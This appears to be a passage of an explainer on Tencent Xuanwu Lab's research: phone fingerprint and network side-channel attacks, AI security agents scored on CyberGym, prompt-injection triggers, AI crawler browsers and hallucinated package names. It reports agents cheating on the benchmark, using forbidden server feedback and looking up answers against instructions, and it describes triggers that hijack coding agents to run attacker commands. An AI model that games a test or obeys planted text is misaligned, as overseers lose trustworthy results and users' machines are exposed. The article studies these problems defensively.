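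The paper's fastest estimate for unlocking a phone is 40 minutes, with the maximum number of fingers enrolled. With one finger enrolled, the estimated average was 2.9 to 13.9 hours on the six phones for which Chen and He made the calculation. The slowest figure, 13.9 hours, is the time needed to make 50,000 guesses at one guess a second.

These estimates seem to assume that the altered images work as well as real ones. In a full trial on a OnePlus 7 Pro, only 71% of the images that should have matched unlocked the phone. At that rate, the slowest average would rise to about 20 hours, still well within the 72 hours after which most Android phones require a passcode. The age of the software matters more for judging the risk in 2023, because the phones ran Android 8 to 11, iOS 14 or Huawei's HarmonyOS 2, and newer versions of Android and iOS were already out.

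Chen and He recommended that makers limit cancelled attempts and encrypt the link from the sensor. *InfinityGauntlet* (Chen, Yu and Zhai, 2023), published that August with Yu Yang as second author, described a related attack. The attack used artificially generated fingerprints and succeeded in under an hour in a demonstration.

### LenOracle

In 2025, the lab returned to networks with LenOracle, joint work with Jianjun Chen's team at Tsinghua University that was presented at the European security conference EuroS&P. Wi-Fi and mobile networks encrypt the data they send by radio but do not hide the length of each transmission. LenOracle uses that length as a side channel, a way to get information without breaking the encryption.

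An attacker needs the addresses and ports of both ends to insert false data into a connection. TCP, the protocol that most apps use to deliver data in order, also requires the right sequence numbers. The researchers worked these out step by step from the lengths of radio transmissions and the way networks translate addresses. The attacker could then send forged packets over the internet, and the victim's network would encrypt and deliver them.

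The researchers inserted a fake text message into a TCP connection on a commercial LTE (4G) network and on Wi-Fi. They also corrupted the victim's stored DNS answers, which can send someone to the wrong website. The post's title also mentions 5G, but the post describes no 5G tests.

The attacker had to be close enough to pick up the victim's radio traffic and able to send packets with a false source address. Apps that encrypt and authenticate their own connections, as secure websites do, should reject the inserted data.

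A separate team had already used the size of encrypted Wi-Fi transmissions to hijack TCP connections in *Off-Path TCP Hijacking in Wi-Fi Networks* (2024). LenOracle extended the approach to a mobile network and to DNS. It also resembles BadTunnel, because in both attacks an outsider learned numbers meant to identify a genuine reply, and the victim's device accepted a forged one.

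## How did AI become a main subject of the lab's work?

In July 2026 the feed of Tencent Xuanwu Lab's Chinese blog held 20 posts. None of the ten posts from November 2018 to June 2021 is about AI, but eight of the ten from December 2023 to February 2026 are. The other two are a post on LenOracle and an essay on quantum computers.

The count of eight is a little generous because it includes a guide to running a large model on cheap hardware and a post on a cryptography flaw that qualifies only because the lab's AI found it. The blog also covers only the lab's public work, which Yu estimates is the smaller part.

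In January 2024, the lab wrote that it had been studying AI for security since before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is earlier than the blog suggests. It said it had done more of this work since the release. The lab has used language models to do security work and attacked AI products to find their weaknesses.

### Language models as analysts

SecEval is a 2023 set of test questions that measures how much language models know about security. Tencent Xuanwu Lab keeps it on GitHub under the name XlabAI, which the lab describes as its AI research team.

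The alert tool of January 2024 applied such knowledge. Security software raises an alert whenever something matches a rule, so many alerts are false, and recognising the real ones often takes a specialist. Guannan Wang and Guancheng Li described the tool as a "robot" that gathers the evidence itself. The most important measure of such a tool is how often it dismisses a real attack, because a busy company may never look at that alert again.

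The robot can run on a customer's premises because some companies don't want to send alert data to an outside cloud service. Privacy was also one reason the lab published the hardware guide in March 2025. The lab ran DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on a machine that cost about 38,000 yuan and had no graphics processors. The model produced at most 7.17 tokens (word fragments) a second, which is roughly as fast as a person reads and enough for one researcher, but far too slow for a busy service.

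### Atuin

The lab has used the name Atuin for more than one system. Tianchu Chen (2026), in *Ghost Dependencies*, dated the original to 2015. It is a software catalogue that finds programs across the internet, then installs and analyses them without anyone adapting it to each one. According to Chen, the World Internet Conference in China honoured it in 2017, and it held more than 50 million applications by February 2026. In a February 2019 post, the lab described an internet-wide search for programs affected by a flaw in the file-compression tool WinRAR. The lab may have used the catalogue for this search, since it would have suited the job well.

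The name first appears on the blog's feed in November 2025, referring to an "automated vulnerability discovery engine". The version that Tencent Xuanwu Lab described in July 2026 is a team of AI agents. A manager agent divides an investigation into stages and assigns them to other agents with different skills. It also records which ideas have failed and what evidence is still missing.

One skill is finding the cause of a flaw by reading the code and running the program. Another is building a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real, usually by crashing the program. A proof of concept is not a full exploit, because a crash alone does not give an attacker control.

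Agents tend to go off track in long investigations, for example by getting stuck or finding a crash unrelated to the flaw they were looking for. To prevent this, the lab wrote down the procedures its experts follow and had the agents work through them with to-do lists. Separate checks detect when an agent has stalled or gone off task and remind it of the procedure.

### The flaw in gnark

In August 2025, Atuin found a serious flaw in gnark, a software library for zero-knowledge proofs. Such proofs let people prove that a statement is true, for instance that they own certain funds, without revealing the data behind it.

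The flaw, CVE-2025-57801, was in how gnark checked digital signatures. A signature includes a number that should be below a fixed limit, but versions before 0.14.0 did not check this, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The arithmetic wraps round at the limit, like the hours on a clock, so a number that is too large can give the same result as the correct one. Someone with a valid signature could therefore make a second one that also passed.

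A payment system that recognised spent money by its signature would treat the second signature as new, so the holder might spend the same money twice. Systems that track spending in another way would not have this problem. The lab noted in its headline that a project of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also used gnark, but using gnark does not by itself make the project vulnerable.

The lab gave the flaw a severity of 8.6 out of 10. Intruder's *CVE-2025-57801* lists that score under the newest version of the rating system and 9.1 under an older one. Two groups at Shanghai Jiao Tong University helped the lab reproduce the flaw. Their work is good evidence that the flaw was real, but it doesn't show how much human help Atuin needed to find it.

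### The CyberGym score

CyberGym is a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in 188 software projects, according to *CyberGym* (2025), the paper that introduced it. In the usual setting, Level 1, an AI system receives a program's source code and a short description of a flaw that the developers have already fixed. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. An input that crashes both probably triggers a different flaw.

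On 2 July 2026 the lab reported that Atuin had solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%) using GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The lab credited the difference to Atuin's design because the model was the same. That is plausible, since a system built by security experts ought to beat a general programming tool at this. But the lab compared its result with a published figure instead of running Claude Code itself. Zhipu may have allowed less time or fewer attempts, or provided different tools, while Atuin had a debugger and could try many inputs before submitting one. The lab also didn't report tests with parts of Atuin switched off, so it is unclear whether the manager, the written procedures or something else made the difference.

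The lab disclosed problems with the run, which first scored 85.1%. After talking to the CyberGym team, it found that Atuin had sometimes used feedback from the benchmark's server about the fixed version of a program, which the rules don't allow. The lab replaced this feedback with a reviewer inside Atuin, and the score fell to 84.0%.

The agents also had internet access and could have looked up the answers. The lab told them not to, then discarded and reran 127 runs in which they looked up answers anyway. Models often ignore such instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on a different set of security tasks with instructions not to cheat. Even under the strictest instructions, eight of them passed some tasks by cheating.

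At worst, if all 127 discarded runs were for different tasks and Atuin solved every one on the rerun, counting them as failures would lower the score only to about 76%. The lab also checked 50 of the remaining successful runs by hand and found no more lookups, though a sample of that size can't rule out lookups in up to about 6% of those runs.

Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym*, published on 17 July 2026, addressed this weakness more directly. The lab ran Atuin again with the newer GLM-5.2 and allowed connections only to model providers, two software package registries and its own internal services. Atuin scored 84.8%. Each version was run only once, so the 0.8-point gain is weak evidence that the newer model is better. The more useful finding is that the score did not fall without web search, although a better model could have offset a small loss.

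Other systems have since scored higher.

| System | Model | CyberGym Level 1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, reported by Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | 68.7% |
| Atuin | GLM-5.1 | 84.0% |
| Atuin | GLM-5.2 | 84.8% |
| NSFOCUS AI | GLM-5.2 | 93.63% |
| NSFOCUS AI | GLM-5.3 | 95.02% |
| TrendAI | Seven models | 97% |

NSFOCUS, Yu's former employer, beat Atuin by almost nine points with the same model. By the lab's reasoning about Claude Code, NSFOCUS had the better system, though the same doubts about comparing separate tests apply. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 itself, so a newer model had nearly matched Atuin's second run within a month of that run. Gibson's *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026) reported that TrendAI, a security company, took first place in August 2026 with a system that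 combines models from four providers.

When CyberGym appeared in 2025, the best systems solved about 20% of the tasks. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the test is now too easy to distinguish the best systems. Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark, so a gap between 90% and 95% may mean little. Atuin trails the top score by more than that, and benchmark errors are less likely to explain its gap.

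At Level 1, a system also receives information about what to look for, which isn't available when a flaw is still unknown. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader test with 920 flaws, in which systems have to find a flaw, prove it exists and repair it. The gnark finding is better evidence than the CyberGym score for the lab's claim that Atuin can discover new flaws. But it is one success, and a user would also want to know how many false alarms Atuin produced alongside it.

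### Keeping secrets out of prompts

The lab published its first blog post about AI in December 2023. In it, Yu Chen, who also worked on BrutePrint, proposed a system called Hide and Seek to protect the privacy of people who use AI. Private information in a prompt usually goes to the servers of the company that runs the model. Hide and Seek removes that information before the prompt leaves the user's device.

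A small model on the device replaces private details with placeholders. The large model in the cloud works on the altered text, and the device then puts the original details back into the large model's answer. The lab said it was the first to propose such protection on the user's device.

By February 2026 the lab was looking at how to use the method with coding agents. These agents upload large pieces of a company's code, which can contain passwords and access keys. A key is fairly easy to hide, since the cloud model rarely needs its value. Personal details are harder to hide, because the answer may depend on them and the text around a placeholder may still reveal who the person is. The method also protects only what the small model detects as private.

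### Taking over an agent

When a language model can run commands, its mistakes can do more damage. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. These attacks can be unreliable, because the same text may work in one conversation and fail in another.

At Black Hat in August 2025, Jiashuo Liang and Guancheng Li presented a more dependable kind of attack, which they called "universal and context-independent triggers". A trigger is a piece of text that makes a model produce exactly what the attacker wants, whatever task it is doing. The output must be exact because a command with one wrong character usually fails. If the model is part of an agent that runs commands, controlling its output can let the attacker run code remotely on the user's computer.

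Liang and Li gave the example of a coding assistant that suddenly starts carrying out malicious instructions. The attack depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The same trigger might make a plain chatbot produce harmful text, but the chatbot couldn't run commands. Limiting an agent's powers and requiring approval for risky commands is therefore safer than relying on the model to detect every attack.

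AI products can also have ordinary software flaws that don't involve fooling a model. In January 2026, the lab announced one in ComfyUI-Manager, CVE-2025-67303. According to the lab, the default configuration let an outsider without an account upload a file and use it to run code on the server. The announcement was the first numbered advisory on the lab's blog since one on Windows printing in June 2021.

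### Browsers on AI servers

Many AI products search the web with a browser that runs on the provider's own servers. In their *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper*, published in February 2026, Li and Wang warned that this puts some of the most complicated and flaw-prone software in common use close to valuable internal systems. They cited a count of more than 1,600 flaws fixed in Chrome between 2020 and 2025.

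On a personal computer, Chrome updates itself and opens web pages in a sandbox. Li and Wang found that developers often keep an older version on servers because they have already tested it. Some also turn off the sandbox because Chrome fails to start in a badly configured container, the isolated package in which many servers run their programs. Attackers can then use flaws that Chrome's makers fixed long ago.

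Li and Wang tested several AI products and described four cases. In each case, they found an outdated browser and got their own code to run in it. One product opened only websites on an approved list, and they got past the list with a redirect from an approved site. Another would not open their test page, but three days later a crawler that the product's documentation did not mention fetched the page.

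In three of the cases they took control of the server. The fourth was a service that takes screenshots of web pages. Its sandbox appeared to be on, but they could still reach the cloud platform's metadata service, which may provide access credentials. Several users and products often share one server browser, so an attacker might also alter what the AI reads for other people.

Li and Wang wrote that the affected products had more than a billion users in total, but this doesn't mean that the tests exposed a billion people's data.

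The lab released SEChrome, an open-source defence that removes browser features a server doesn't need, restricts which files the browser can open and allows only approved programs to start. Li and Wang assumed that some unknown flaw will always remain, so they tried to limit what an attacker can do after breaking in. Controls on files and programs alone would not have stopped the request to the metadata service, so a company also needs to separate the browser from its internal network.

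### Ghost dependencies

Most software relies on packages that other people published in online registries. A coding agent often chooses and installs these packages without asking the user. In February 2026 Tianchu Chen described two ways this goes wrong and called them "ghost dependencies". The model may choose an old version that was common in its training data or invent a package that does not exist.

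Chen tested a popular coding model, identified only as "Model A", with ordinary requests that contained no malicious text. For websites written in Python, it almost always chose versions from 2023 or earlier. Chen also had an agent build and launch a complete web application. The agent included a component with a known critical flaw that could have let an attacker steal data from the application's database.

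The model invented packages mostly when a request was unusual, such as when Chen asked for something to improve a website's visual effects. In such tests it made up a name up to 40% of the time. The names followed a few patterns, so an attacker could predict one, register a package under it and wait for agents to install it.

To test whether this would work, the lab registered one of the names in a public registry, using a package with no executable code. The package had more than 500 downloads in 20 days, excluding copies made by mirror servers. This was almost a thousandth of the real package's downloads and well above the number for unused packages. The lab then deleted the contents but kept the name so that nobody could misuse it.

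The experiment shows that something was requesting a package that had not existed, but some of the downloads may have come from people or automated scanners rather than AI agents. The 40% was the highest rate in scenarios that Chen chose, so it is weak evidence about everyday use. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the model is unnamed.

Companies commonly check packages after a developer submits code. Chen argued that this is too late for an agent, which may already have installed the package and run its code. In response, the lab made a free plugin, also called Atuin, for Tencent Cloud's CodeBuddy Code. It checks each package before the agent installs it or adds it to the project's list. Depending on the risk, the plugin lets the agent continue, has it try again or blocks the installation.

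It can also silently switch to a safer version or correct an invented package name. This is convenient, but a newer version may not work with the rest of the program, and a developer who doesn't know about the switch may have trouble finding the cause. Developers who use other tools can follow the same rule by confirming that a package exists and is up to date before they let an agent install it.
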